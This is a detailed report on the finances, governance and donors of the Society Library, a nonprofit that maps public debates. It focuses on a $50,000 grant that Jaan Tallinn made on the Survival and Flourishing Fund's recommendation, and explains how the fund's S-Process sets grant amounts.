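# The Society Library's funding: the Survival and Flourishing Fund grant, other donors and governance

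## What the Society Library is and how it is governed

The Society Library is a small American nonprofit that collects the arguments, claims and evidence people offer about contested public questions and links them into databases for the public. Jamie Joyce founded it and runs it as president and executive director. It appears in tax records as The Benjamin Franklin Society Library Inc. Most of its money comes from grants and gifts. In the second half of 2022, it received a $50,000 grant through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which evaluates applications and recommends grants to donors, mainly the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

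### The Diablo Canyon map

Joyce calls the group's main products debate maps, which are structured displays of the positions people take on a question, with the arguments and evidence on every side. The map she describes in most detail covers Diablo Canyon, California's last remaining nuclear power plant. In a late 2022 interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 076*, she said that a modest grant paid for the work and that the commission was to answer the single question of what should happen to the plant. Its two reactors were then due to close in 2024 and 2025.

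Her team gathered news stories, scholarly articles, books, documentaries, television clips and politicians' statements, and pulled out the separate claims. They found that people held nine positions rather than two. Some wanted the plant to close on schedule, some wanted it to close at once, and some wanted it to stay open, but only if the utility PG&E stopped running it.

The map lists arguments for and against each position. Each argument is broken down into the claims it relies on, and each claim has its own evidence and arguments from supporters and critics. Joyce's usual example is the claim that nuclear energy is the safest form of energy production. A reader who opens a claim like that can find several wordings of it, some simple enough for a fourth-grader, along with quotations from the sources where analysts found it and archived copies of those sources. In *Your Attempt To Refute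 Argument Maps Will Not Work*, Joyce counts more than 20 kinds of links between items, such as supporting a claim, qualifying it, presupposing it or offering a counterexample to it.

The analysts label a claim to show that they looked for evidence and found none, have not checked it yet, or find it too vague or too large to check. They do not mark anything as true or false.

Doing all this by hand is slow. Joyce says the Diablo Canyon map contains 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from more than 5,000 references, and took roughly 8,000 hours of labour, or nearly an hour and a half per item. She wrote the post as a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander and had the AI model Claude rewrite it in his style, so its flourishes deserve little weight. But the figures are specific, and the item count is roughly in line with the 5,000 or so arguments she mentioned to Rutt. The map is unfinished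 because the team stopped when the grant ran out.

Joyce told Rutt that one very small grant had started a COVID-19 collection. Her analysts picked up hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin as early as March 2020, but the group then had no money to keep following them. For climate change, the team had found 278 subtopics of debate, which all fitted under six questions. It had published neither collection at the time of the interview. Grants to the Society Library have therefore mostly paid for analysts' time, and their size has determined how much of a debate the group could map.

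That may be changing. Posting as JamieTheJoyce in *Mapping policy issues with debate graphs* on the Hacker News forum, she reported that the group now automates the work with language models and search agents. In her reply to Alexander, she says the newer maps are ten times the size of the old one. She also says that OpenAI's policy team and a mediator who advises cities on ballot decisions are among those who have come to her for help. These are her own accounts of demand, and she doesn't specify who paid for what.

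### From the Junto to a library of arguments

The name comes from Joyce's reading. In Benjamin Franklin's autobiography, she found the phrase "in the sincere spirit of inquiry after truth", which he used to describe the debates at the Junto, his Philadelphia club. She says this phrase moved her to found the organisation. The longer version, which also rejects any "fondness for dispute or desire of victory", is now its motto.

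The Junto also produced a library. According to the Library Company's *About LCP*, Franklin persuaded the club's members in 1731 to pool their money for books that none of them could have afforded alone, and the subscription library they set up still exists. Debate maps are fairly similar, in that hardly anyone can spend 8,000 hours reading about one power plant, but a group can do it once and share the result with everyone else.

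Joyce previously worked in international development. Foresight Institute's *Jamie Joyce*, a speaker profile, says she oversaw 30 projects in more than 20 countries. Her first plans for the Society Library were more political than the present ones. Handshake's *The Society Library*, a profile on a student jobs site with reviews by interns from 2019, describes programmes called The Internet Government, The Great American Debate and AI Politician, and an ambition to reinvent the legislative process without replacing it. Idealist's *The Society Library* instead describes a free digital library that starts with the most polarising issues and may one day include philosophy and spirituality. By 2024 the emphasis had moved towards decision-makers. You Are Not So Smart's *How one organization is attempting to end analysis paralysis* (2024) presented the databases as a tool that a committee, or an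 official whose job affects millions, could use. Donors who gave in different years may therefore have had different projects in mind.

### Legal identity

The charity's federal employer identification number (EIN), the surest way to find it in any database, is 46-0928860. Its address is a post office box on Curry Ford Road in Orlando, Florida. Cause IQ's *Benjamin Franklin Society Library*, a profile compiled from tax filings, gives 2014 as the year it formed, but Joyce may have incorporated it earlier. Internal Revenue Service (IRS) data reproduced in 501c3lookup's *Benjamin Franklin Society Library Inc* lists November 2014 as the "ruling date", the month in which the IRS recognised the tax exemption. It is therefore safer to say that the charity has been tax-exempt since November 2014 than that it was formed that year.

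The exemption falls under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which covers charitable, educational, scientific and similar organisations. Such an organisation pays no federal income tax on its charitable income, and its donors can deduct their gifts. In return it must work for public purposes, file an annual return and show recent returns to anyone who asks. It may pay people reasonably for their work but may not otherwise pass income to insiders. It may not support or oppose candidates for office, and lobbying can be only a limited part of its work.

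The limit on lobbying matters to the Society Library because its maps cover ballot measures and pending legislation, and its founder reports that a senator asked her what policy to pass. But the tax rules do not count nonpartisan analysis as lobbying if it gives a full and fair account of the facts. A map that sets out all nine positions on a power plant easily fits that description, though one that argued for a single position on a bill might not.

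The IRS classes the Society Library as a 501(c)(3) publicly supported charity rather than a private foundation, the usual form for an organization funded by one family or company. To meet the standard test, a charity must get at least a third of its support over five years from the public or government. Gifts from any one individual count towards that third only up to 2 percent of total support, while grants from other public charities generally count in full.

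This gives a charity with few backers a reason to welcome money from a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor recommends gifts from the account, and the sponsor makes them in its own name. These gifts are also harder to trace, since public records may list only the sponsor.

### The board and Joyce's pay

The Society Library files Form 990-EZ, the short annual return open to charities with receipts under $200,000 and assets under $500,000. Cause IQ lists one for each year from 2020 to 2023. The fullest published list of the board comes from the last of these, in Intellispect's *Benjamin Franklin Society Library Inc*, which names three directors:

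| Director | Office | Pay in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Jamie Joyce | President | $10,000 |
| Julia Bossman | None listed | $0 |
| Sharon Hammond | Treasurer | $0 |

Intellispect gives no biography for Bossman and is the only source for the spelling of her surname, so identifying her with anyone of a similar name would need further evidence. Hammond may be more than an outside treasurer. An intern who reviewed the organisation on Handshake worked there in the summer of 2019 under supervisors called "Jamie and Sharon". If this Sharon was Hammond, two of the three directors have run the daily work, leaving only one who might offer an outside view.

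Cause IQ gives a different figure for Joyce's pay, $25,240, without a year. Its other financial data is for 2023, so a reader could easily assume the pay is too. But Intellispect ties the $10,000 directly to the year ending December 2023, so the larger sum most likely comes from another year's return. The difference matters for a charity this small, because $10,000 is about a fifth of what it spent in 2023 and $25,240 would be more than half. Until someone checks the earlier returns, $10,000 is the figure to use for 2023, and $25,240 should be left undated. Neither would be a full-time salary for an executive director, and Cause IQ classes the charity as having no full-time employees.

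On paper, a board like this can check quite a lot. Boards normally decide by majority, so two unpaid directors can outvote a paid founder on her salary, the budget, or a gift with awkward conditions. If Joyce leaves the room while the others set her pay, as the IRS encourages, the decision rests with people who gain nothing from it.

The board's weaknesses are its small size and its access to information. With three directors, Joyce needs only one ally to carry any vote. If she recuses herself, two directors are left, and a single absence leaves one. The unpaid directors presumably learn most of what they know about the organisation from the person they oversee. Federal law does not require a charity this size to have an outside audit. None of this suggests wrongdoing, and many small charities are in the same position. Overpayment is hardly a concern at $10,000 a year. Such a board would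 find it harder to notice a gradual change in which questions the group maps and which donors determine that choice.

The Society Library's governance is also hard to assess because it files Form 990-EZ. That form omits the full Form 990's questions about how many directors are independent, whether the charity has a written conflict-of-interest policy and how it set its chief executive's pay. The Society Library may well have such a policy, but its tax returns would not show it. Its profiles on Cause IQ, Idealist and Charity Navigator include no bylaws, advisory board or rules about donors.

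### Neutrality, and what it leaves out

The organisation describes itself as nonpartisan in *The Society Library*, a donation page on the prediction-market site Manifold. Speaking to Rutt, Joyce supported this claim mostly by describing her analysts' methods. She counted 22 techniques that they use against their own biases. In one, taken from a CIA manual on intelligence analysis, the analyst turns a claim into its exact opposite and builds the best possible case for that opposite. Analysts also use search tools that draw on sources from both political sides, and several people look at the same material.

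She added that she would like analysts to code the same content independently, so that the group could measure how often they agree. In 2022 the group had not yet done this, but she hoped to with more money. The delay is a pity, because agreement rates would give outsiders a number to judge, and they mostly have to take the other techniques on trust.

The group also publishes its policies on handling knowledge as open documents that anyone can comment on. One addresses the complaint that including fringe views in a library lends them weight. After critics on Twitter objected to its promise of "equal inquiry" into all points of view, the group changed the wording to equal scrutiny. Joyce defended including fringe views, telling Rutt that a collection about the Earth would certainly include the flat-Earth case along with the counterarguments.

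Joyce cited the Society Library's platinum rating from GuideStar, a directory of nonprofits, as evidence of its openness, and said she believed only about 2 percent of US charities held one. GuideStar awards its seals for disclosure, based largely on information that charities supply themselves, so a donor can learn little from the rating about whether the Society Library's maps are fair. Charity Navigator, which lists the organisation as *Benjamin Franklin Society Library Inc*, has not rated it because the required public data is missing, so the lack of a rating should not count against it.

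Joyce's list does not cover money. Nearly every safeguard on it concerns an analyst's bias, but a funder's influence would enter earlier, in the choice of subject and question. Joyce told Rutt that asking a question immediately shuts out whatever is irrelevant to it, so her team normally surveys a debate before wording the questions. For Diablo Canyon, the question came from outside at the start, and work on the map stopped because the grant ended. The question was broad, and the nine positions suggest that it did not narrow the answers much. Still, it would be easy to write and publish a rule on who may set a question and on naming the funder beside each map.

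General support, meaning money not tied to a particular project, avoids part of this problem because the charity chooses the subject. Wanting the same donor to give again can still influence the charity in subtler ways.

That pull would be strongest where donors hold firm views on a map's subject. SFF and Tallinn are close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Tallinn is also one of the best-known funders of work on the dangers of advanced AI. Joyce has presented her method as a tool for that field in Foresight Institute's *Bridging to the Gap to the Security Field @ Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*, and she suggests that AI labs could use a map to learn which of eleven positions on AI development their users favour. There is no sign that any donor has tried to shape a map, but a reader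 of a map on AI policy would have good reason to want to know who paid for it.

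## What the Survival and Flourishing Fund's records show

SFF's published evidence for the 2022 grant is one row in a table. The row appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022), the page that announced the results of the funding round. In full, it reads:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Round | SFF-2022-H2 (second half of 2022) |
| Source | Jaan Tallinn |
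| Organization | The Society Library |
| Amount | $50,000 |
| Receiving charity | The Benjamin Franklin Society Library Inc. |
| Purpose | General Support of The Society Library |

The receiving charity is the legal entity that takes the money for a recommended project. Several groups in the round had to use another organization for this. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong, was to get its $1,000,000 through the Center for Applied Rationality. The Society Library could take the money under its own legal name. SFF usually adds the applicant's name to the purpose line when it differs from the receiving charity's, so the line may look like support for one project inside a larger charity. The money was not tied to any particular map.

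A secondary site dates the grant to July 2022, which is almost certainly wrong. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022), applications were due on 30 August and SFF planned to pay out the grants by the end of November. Someone may have turned "H2" into July because it is the first month of the half-year. The results page gives no day or month for any payment, so the recommendation can safely be dated only to the second half of 2022, and the money could have arrived in early 2023.

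### Whose money it was

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund". In its answers to applicants, SFF (2026) states that it is not a grantmaking entity and distributes no grants.

SFF keeps a donor-advised fund in its own name at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and occasionally uses other donor-advised funds. An affiliated company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, handles grants to for-profit businesses, and Tallinn is its main client. SFF's master list of recommendations gives "SFF DAF", meaning the donor-advised fund, as the source of every grant in the earliest rounds. Individual donors' names begin to appear in 2020.

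"An SFF grant" to the Society Library is shorthand for a $50,000 gift from Tallinn that SFF recommended. SFF's entry names him as the source but doesn't identify the legal entity that sent the money. If the gift went through a donor-advised fund, a search of tax records for SFF or Tallinn could easily miss it.

SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports work on existential risks (risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential). That money had also come from Tallinn. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher who co-founded the Berkeley group, set up SFF with Tallinn's support and helped design its method for choosing grants. Other donors have joined some rounds, including the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb in 2020 and 2021 and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz in 2026. Tallinn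 funded every listed grant in the Society Library's round.

### How the S-Process arrives at an amount

SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Six evaluators, known as Recommenders, took part in the 2022 round. Nick Hay, Alyssa Vance and Scott Garrabrant agreed to make their names public and the other three did not. Tallinn was the Funder, the donor whose money the round allocates and who makes the final decision. The process went roughly like this:

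1. Each Recommender gave every application a marginal value function, which is an estimate of how much good the next dollar would do once the applicant already had a given amount. The first $10,000 might keep a small charity open, while the tenth $10,000 might only buy nicer software, so the value normally falls as the amount rises.
2. The Recommenders discussed the applications and revised their functions as the round went on.
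3. Tallinn wrote functions of the same kind for the Recommenders themselves, to express how much he valued letting each of them direct another dollar.
4. Software used all these functions to simulate many ways of delegating the money, and produced an amount for each applicant.
5. Tallinn could make some final adjustments to the amounts.

He had also published a statement of his priorities, though SFF leaves evaluators free to support applications outside them.

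Nobody votes in this procedure, which affects how to read a small grant like this one. An invented, much simplified example shows why. Suppose a Funder has $300,000 and lets three Recommenders direct $100,000 each, and the two applicants are a library and a laboratory. The numbers below are each Recommender's estimate of the good that one more dollar would do.

| Recommender (invented) | Library, first $50,000 | Library, next $50,000 | Laboratory, any dollar up to $300,000 |
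|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Each Recommender's share goes, dollar by dollar, to whichever organization that person values most at that point. A's first $50,000 goes to the library, which A values at 10 per dollar, compared with 6 for the laboratory. After that, A values the library at only 2 per dollar, so A's other $50,000 goes to the laboratory. B and C send everything to the laboratory. The library ends up with $50,000 and the laboratory with $250,000.

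A committee that averaged the scores and always funded the highest average would have given the library nothing, because the library's first $50,000 averages about 3.7 and the laboratory averages about 7.3 throughout. The library would also have lost a vote by two to one. It gets its money because one person with a share of the budget was keen on it.

The size of the library's grant depends on how much money the Funder lets A direct and how much of it A wants to go to the library, and has little to do with B and C. The library would have received $30,000 if A could direct only that much, but still $50,000 if A could direct $200,000, because A thinks further money would do more good at the laboratory. So a small grant can come from an enthusiast with a small share, or from one who sees only a modest use for the money. It could also come from several people with mild interest, if they had fewer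 good alternatives.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) intends its system to generally favour things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund, and notes that the results do not especially represent the group's average opinion. The Society Library's entry therefore most likely means that at least one of the six Recommenders thought well of the organisation. The entry can't show that all six did, and because Tallinn can adjust the amounts, it isn't certain that even one did. Recommenders may publish their own inputs if they protect the anonymity of the others, so one of them could still settle the question.

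SFF also lets Recommenders publicly disendorse a grant, which it marks with an asterisk. Neither the Society Library nor any of the other 27 recipients in this round has one. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't distinguish the Society Library from the others, and a Recommender who thought a grant merely useless might not bother to object in public.

### A small grant in a $9.5 million round

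The results page lists 28 recommended grants totaling $9,549,000. The Society Library's $50,000 is about 0.5 percent of that total and a quarter of the median grant, which was $200,000. Only two grants were smaller: $25,000 for the researcher Elizabeth Van Nostrand and $10,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab. The largest was $2,179,000 for the Alignment Research Center's work on AI safety.

These sums depend slightly on which SFF page one uses. The results page lists $200,000 for Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, while the master list shows $150,000. With the lower figure, the total is $9,499,000 and the median is $198,000. The Society Library's share is still about 0.5 percent, and its grant is still the third smallest.

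The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives a third total for the round: $10 million distributed, compared with an earlier estimate of $8 million. The gap between this total and the listed grants could be due to rounding or to grants missing from the results page, which SFF says covers most of the final recommendations.

The $50,000 grant was about as much as the Society Library spent in all of 2023. As general support, it could keep a very small organisation going for a year or pay for part of a map, but it could hardly have paid for a second handmade map on the scale of the Diablo Canyon one. Joyce says that map took 8,000 hours. Spread over that time, the grant comes to $6.25 an hour, below the federal minimum wage of $7.25 at the time.

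None of the $50,000 appears to have come early as a Speculation Grant, which individual volunteers called Speculators can approve from set budgets before a round ends. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025), SFF subtracts any Speculation Grant an applicant has already received from the round's recommendation and recommends the remainder, or nothing if the Speculation Grant was larger. The Center for Election Science had a Speculation Grant of $50,000 and a recommendation of $437,000, which left $387,000 to come. The Oxford China Policy Lab had already been granted $13,645, more than its $10,000 recommendation, so it was due nothing further.

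The results page shows Speculation Grants for six of the 28 recipients. The Society Library isn't one of them, so there is no Speculation Grant to add to or subtract from its $50,000. It may have missed the 23 August cutoff for requesting early money, or it may have asked and found no Speculator willing to approve the request. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, which lists early grants under the programme, is plainly incomplete because it omits all six of the Speculation Grants on the results page. The Society Library's absence from that list is therefore almost no evidence about whether it received one.

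### Whether the money arrived

An SFF recommendation does not prove that a grant was paid. SFF warned on the results page that some grants might not happen if they proved too difficult or time-consuming for the Funder to finalise. According to its current guidance, checks by a donor-advised fund can delay a payment by one to three months. SFF does not generally track what grantees do afterwards, and it leaves any reporting requirements to whoever pays the money.

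Still, the grant probably went through. In its announcements, SFF describes the round's money as "distributed", but for several later rounds it says "expected to be distributed". The Society Library's $50,000 was still on the master list, unchanged, four years later. If the lower figure for Longview is a correction, SFF does sometimes revise entries, and it might also have changed one for a grant that fell through. But the Longview discrepancy could just as easily be a typing error, and the announcements and the master list both come from SFF, so neither independently confirms the other.

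Better proof would have to come from the payer's or the Society Library's records. The amount alone isn't enough to identify the payment, because Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs donate, is also recorded as having given $50,000.

### No second grant on the list

A copy of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's master list from 16 November 2026 covers 14 S-Process rounds, from the third quarter of 2019 to the 2026 Main Round. Neither "The Society Library" nor its legal name appears in any round except SFF-2022-H2. The list also covers grants that SFF made through its Initiative Committee in 2024 without asking for applications, and the Society Library is not among the recipients. On this evidence, it has received one SFF grant.

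SFF expected its 2026 Main Round to distribute $63.64 million, more than six times the total for the Society Library's round, so a shortage of money is not an obvious explanation. But SFF does not name unsuccessful applicants or give them feedback, so an outsider usually can't tell whether a missing charity was turned down or never applied. Past recipients have to apply again for each round, and different evaluators assess them. By 2025 there were twelve Recommenders in three separate tracks, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), and none of the nine who agreed to be named was among the three named in 2022.

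The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives a partial view of the applicants who missed out. SFF simulated what the Recommenders would have done with another $5 million or $15 million, and some groups on the resulting list, such as the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, had received no recommendation in the round itself. The list does not include the Society Library's legal name. Either the Society Library did not apply in 2025, or even an extra $15 million would not have brought it enough to qualify for the list, which required at least $100,000 or a tenth of the amount requested.

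The master list also does not include every gift that SFF or Tallinn might have made. It omits some Speculation Grants that never led to an S-Process recommendation, such as $250,000 for a group called Silent Cry. Funders may also use what they learned from a round to give to an applicant the S-Process did not endorse, and such a gift need not appear on any SFF page. Tallinn could therefore have made a later private gift to the Society Library, though there is no sign of one.

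The 2026 theme rounds could still add to the Society Library's one grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Besides the Main Round, the fund invited applications for three smaller rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2–4 million for each and results due by the end of November 2026. The mid-November copy of the master list has no results from any of them. The climate change round would suit the Society Library best because it has an unpublished collection on the subject, but nothing indicates that it applied. After November 2026, any statement that it has received only one grant will need checking against those results.

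## What tax filings show about income and other donors

The $50,000 grant was a large gift for the Society Library, equal to 29 percent of its revenue for 2022, or 26 percent of its revenue for 2023 if the money did not arrive until that year. The revenue figures come from the charity's Form 990-EZ returns, which several companies summarise online.

| Year to December | Revenue | Spending | Assets at year end |
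|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $49,000 (estimate) | about $40,000 (estimate) | — |
| 2021 | — | — | — |
| 2022 | $172,267 | at least $104,000 (estimate) | $67,978 |
| 2023 | $189,311 | $47,895 | $202,667 |

The 2023 figures are the most reliable because Cause IQ and Intellispect report the same revenue and spending. All the revenue came from contributions. The Society Library took in $141,416 more than it spent, and its assets at the end of the year would have covered 4.2 years of spending at the 2023 rate.

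The 2022 revenue and assets come from 501c3lookup. The summary text there gives no year for them, but the IRS data below it lists a tax period of December 2022. The summary also gives the charity a November financial year, apparently a mix-up with the November 2014 ruling date. The 2022 and 2023 figures fit together well. Assets grew by $134,689 during 2023, about $6,700 less than the surplus, and paying off a small debt could explain the difference.

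If the charity did not start 2022 in debt, it had at least $172,267 to spend that year. It finished the year with no more than $67,978, so it must have spent at least $104,289, more than twice what it spent in 2023.

The 2020 estimates are less certain. Intellispect reports average annual growth over four years of 56.7 percent for revenue and 6.5 percent for spending. The 2020 amounts in the table follow from the 2023 figures if these rates are compound and start from 2020. If they start from 2019, revenue in that year was closer to $31,000.

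Cause IQ lists no returns before 2020. The Society Library may have been too small to need to file one. Charities with income under $50,000 can send the IRS an electronic postcard instead, according to *Founders Pledge Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax filings. The postcard contains no accounts. Cause IQ's list also stops at 2023, although the 2024 and 2025 returns have since come due.

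The $202,667 reserve would have lasted less than two years, not four, at the charity's 2022 rate of spending. Joyce's account of maps left unfinished for lack of money was plausible in late 2022, when she spoke to Rutt, but it fits the charity's finances less well a year later. By then the charity had enough to pay for much more mapping than it was doing, unless donors had restricted the money to other projects or much of it had arrived in the last weeks of 2023.

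### Donors in other organisations' filings

Grantmaking charities have to list the organisations they support in their own returns. Cause IQ has matched entries from those lists to the Society Library and names four grantmakers:

| Donor | Amount | Period | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOIC Charity | $45,000 | Probably the year to June 2021 or June 2022 | — |
| FOIC Charity | $38,000 | Year to June 2023 | Maintenance of library |
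| Founders Pledge | $50,000 | 2022 or earlier | — |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $10,000 | 2023 or earlier | Education |
| Internet Archive | $8,000 | 2023 or earlier | General support |

Most of these periods are inferences, because Cause IQ records when it found a grant, which can be a year or more after the payment. For example, it found the Founders Pledge grant in August 2023, before Founders Pledge could have filed a return for that year. Cause IQ lists at least one more grant but does not name it on its public page. That grant appears below the Internet Archive's in a list that seems to run from largest to smallest, so it was probably $8,000 or less.

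FOIC Charity gave the most of the four, $83,000 in all. It is a Las Vegas grantmaker with about $12.8 million in assets and an unpaid president, David J. Berardo. According to Cause IQ's *Foic Charity*, it filed as an ordinary charity until June 2022 and as a private foundation from the following year. It describes its work by listing the organisations it was set up to support, which include FOIC Forums and Pay-it-forward.org but not the Society Library.

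Nothing in FOIC's other grants suggests an interest in argument mapping or existential risk. The grants database Granted AI lists those for the year to June 2023. The largest was $75,000 for Speedway Children's Charity, and the second largest, a fifth of the total, went to the Society Library. Others went to the University of California, a group helping people in Puerto Rico and the Crocker Art Museum in Sacramento. "Maintenance of library" looks like a stock phrase rather than a reference to a building, because FOIC's gift to the Crocker was for "maintenance of museum". A personal connection might explain the two gifts better than a grant programme would, though no public record identifies such a connection.

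The Society Library can't count on FOIC for a steady income. Grantable, another grants database, shows in *Foic Charity* that FOIC gave $800,182 in the year to June 2022, $189,650 the following year, $475,000 in 2024 and $60,000 in 2025. All of the 2025 money went to the University of California, but the Society Library could have been among the eight recipients in 2024.

The Internet Archive, the nonprofit digital library that runs the Wayback Machine, is a more natural supporter, since the Society Library keeps archived copies of its sources. It gave $8,000 for general support.

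These five grants total $151,000. Adding SFF's $50,000 gives $201,000, if the Founders Pledge grant was separate money. The Society Library's combined revenue for 2022 and 2023 was $361,578. Even if all these gifts arrived in those two years, about $160,000, or 44 percent of the revenue, came from other sources.

### Is the Founders Pledge grant Tallinn's?

The $50,000 from Founders Pledge could be the same money as the $50,000 that SFF recommended. Tallinn might have given it to Founders Pledge, which then paid the Society Library in its own name. If so, counting them as separate grants would overstate the charity's known support by $50,000.

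Founders Pledge has made grants that closely resemble SFF's. GrantExec's *Founders Pledge Inc*, a list of its larger grants, includes $1.92 million to the Center for Applied Rationality for "General Support Of Lightcone Infrastructure And Coordination Project". SFF usually words its grants this way, and it used the same intermediary for Lightcone in 2022. Founders Pledge also gave about $1.85 million to the Alignment Research Center for "General Support Of Arc Evals Team". GrantExec labels these grants 2024, but Intellispect's *Founders Pledge Inc* lists the same total, $33,029,496, for the year ending December 2023.

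However, neither sum matches the amount SFF recommended for the same group in the Society Library's round, so if these were SFF grants, they probably came from another round. Founders Pledge also has its own reasons to support such groups, since it runs a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, according to Grantable's *Founders Pledge Inc*, and advises many entrepreneurs who could have chosen the Society Library themselves. Its name in SFF's records is also weak evidence that these were SFF grants. In the 2026 round, SFF lists Founders Pledge's British company as the charity receiving money for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, not as the one paying it out.

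Knowing the year of the $50,000 grant would help a great deal in determining whether it was Tallinn's. Once GrantExec's year labels are moved back one year to match the accounts on ProPublica, the median Founders Pledge grant was $54,500 in 2021 and $244,000 in 2022. A $50,000 grant would have been ordinary in 2021, but it would have come before SFF's round opened, so it could not have been Tallinn's. In 2022 it would have been unusually small for Founders Pledge and exactly the size SFF recommended.

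If Founders Pledge passed the money on, it probably did not use a donor-advised fund in the legal sense. It filed as a private foundation through 2023, and under US law only public charities can have donor-advised funds. ProPublica shows a donor-advised fund on its 2024 return. Before then, a donor could still have given to Founders Pledge and asked it to make a particular grant, with much the same result.

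The two are more likely than not the same money, but this is a guess based on the amount, the timing and Founders Pledge's associations. Its 2022 return could settle this, because private foundations must list each grant and its purpose. An entry reading "General Support of The Society Library" would nearly prove it. Until someone checks, the total for the known grants is best given as $151,000 to $201,000.

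### The Silicon Valley payment

The $10,000 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation is not necessarily a second SFF grant. SFF has a donor-advised fund there, but many other donors also hold accounts at the foundation, and it makes grants of its own. The foundation's tax return lists the recipient of a gift but not the account it came from.

The details don't suggest a link to SFF either. The amount is a fifth of what SFF recommended, and the stated purpose is "Education", whereas SFF wrote "General Support". A letter from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation naming the account, or a statement from SFF, would be good evidence of a link. Without either, the foundation is the only identified donor.

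### Small gifts, cryptocurrency and paid research

Public fundraising pages account for very little of the missing income. Six supporters had given the Society Library $103 in total through Manifold. *The Society Library*, its page on the cryptocurrency donation platform The Giving Block, shows that the charity accepts such gifts but gives no usable total. A single large cryptocurrency gift could matter a lot at this scale, but the accounts would include it only as part of contributions.

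Founders Pledge is the only one of the four grantmakers with clear ties to effective altruism. Individuals in that movement may have given some of the money whose source is unidentified, but the filings don't show whether they did.

The Society Library also offers research and consulting, but it reported no income from services in 2023. Either nobody paid for such work that year or the payments took the form of grants. A charity should record income from services when a client pays for a report mainly for its own use, but a funder's payment for a map that anyone can read is usually a contribution, even if the funder picked the question. The Diablo Canyon commission was a grant, so commissions of that kind would not show up separately.

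### Why most donors stay hidden

A charity of this size generally has to tell the IRS the names of donors who give $5,000 or more in a year. For public charities, the IRS removes those names from the copy it releases. The public can see the total on the Society Library's return but has to look for the donors in other organisations' filings.

That method finds some kinds of donor much more easily than others. A private foundation must list every grant, so FOIC's return includes gifts as small as $100. A public charity only has to name American organisations to which it gave more than $5,000. Individuals and ordinary companies file nothing that the public can see. If Tallinn had sent his $50,000 directly, it would appear in the Society Library's revenue but not in any American grantmaker's return. The known donors are mostly institutions because institutions have to report, and individuals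 may well have given more.

Form 990-EZ combines gifts and grants of every kind on one line and omits most governance questions. The Society Library would have had to file the full Form 990, which requires more detail, if its 2023 revenue had been $10,689 higher.

### The public support test

The tax rules give a rough idea of how widely the undisclosed donations must be spread among donors. At least a third of support must be public, measured over the current year and the four before it, and the 2 percent limit applies to a donor's combined gifts over those five years. Any amount above the limit counts toward total support but not public support, so a large gift can lower the public percentage.

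Suppose total support over five years was $500,000, an invented round number. The limit for each donor is then $10,000, and the route a gift takes makes a big difference:

| How $50,000 arrives | Amount that counts as public |
|---|---|
| One individual's cheque | $10,000 |
| A private foundation's grant | $10,000 |
| A donor-advised fund at a public charity | $50,000 |
| 500 individual gifts of $100 | $50,000 |

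The third row reflects the rules in force for these returns.

In this example, the Society Library would need $166,667 in public support. Only $10,000 of FOIC's $83,000 would count, and only $10,000 of the $50,000 from Founders Pledge. The Silicon Valley and Internet Archive gifts would count in full, bringing the total to $38,000. The remaining $128,667 would have to come from other public charities or from at least 13 more people, whose gifts would each count for up to $10,000.

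IRS data on 501c3lookup lists the Society Library as publicly supported, which suggests that it has either a fair number of smaller donors or more money from public charities than Cause IQ found. This is weak evidence, because the classification may carry over from earlier years. A charity that falls short of the usual test can also qualify with only 10 percent public support if it shows that it actively seeks money from the public and meets other conditions, such as having a board that represents the community. In the example, reaching 10 percent would take just $12,000 more, which two donors could supply.

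If the Society Library failed both tests two years in a row, it would become a private foundation. It would then owe tax on its investment income, face stricter rules on dealings with insiders, and have to publicly name its large donors.

The actual percentage is in Schedule A, an attachment to the Form 990-EZ that the Society Library must show to anyone who asks. The 2023 copy should also list contributions for each year from 2019, which would fill most of the gaps in the organization's revenue history. It should also give the combined amount by which large donors exceeded the 2 percent limit.

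## Why donors concerned with existential risk fund public reasoning

The Survival and Flourishing Fund published no reason for the Society Library's grant, and its results page gives none for any of the 28 recipients. Any account of the motive is therefore an inference from Tallinn's general priorities, Joyce's description of her work and the other groups that received money.

### What Tallinn and Joyce have said

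In his early 2022 statement of philanthropic priorities, Tallinn wrote that his main purpose was to reduce existential risks from advanced technologies such as AI. He considered this cause important because every other charitable cause depends on humanity still existing. He thought it tractable because relatively few institutions drive technological progress, and neglected because it still received little money. He expected to turn down most requests from popular causes such as education, healthcare and the arts, though he had nothing against them. He preferred projects that explicitly addressed existential risk but didn't strictly require this.

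A free library of arguments about a nuclear power plant isn't an obvious fit for a funder concerned with existential risk, and a strict reader might have classed it as education. But Tallinn was giving other people a lot of freedom with his money. Aaronson (2022) announced in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* that Tallinn had given him $200,000 to distribute to charities as he saw fit, ideally for something connected with the survival and flourishing of civilisation. SFF's Recommenders could also recommend grants outside Tallinn's priorities.

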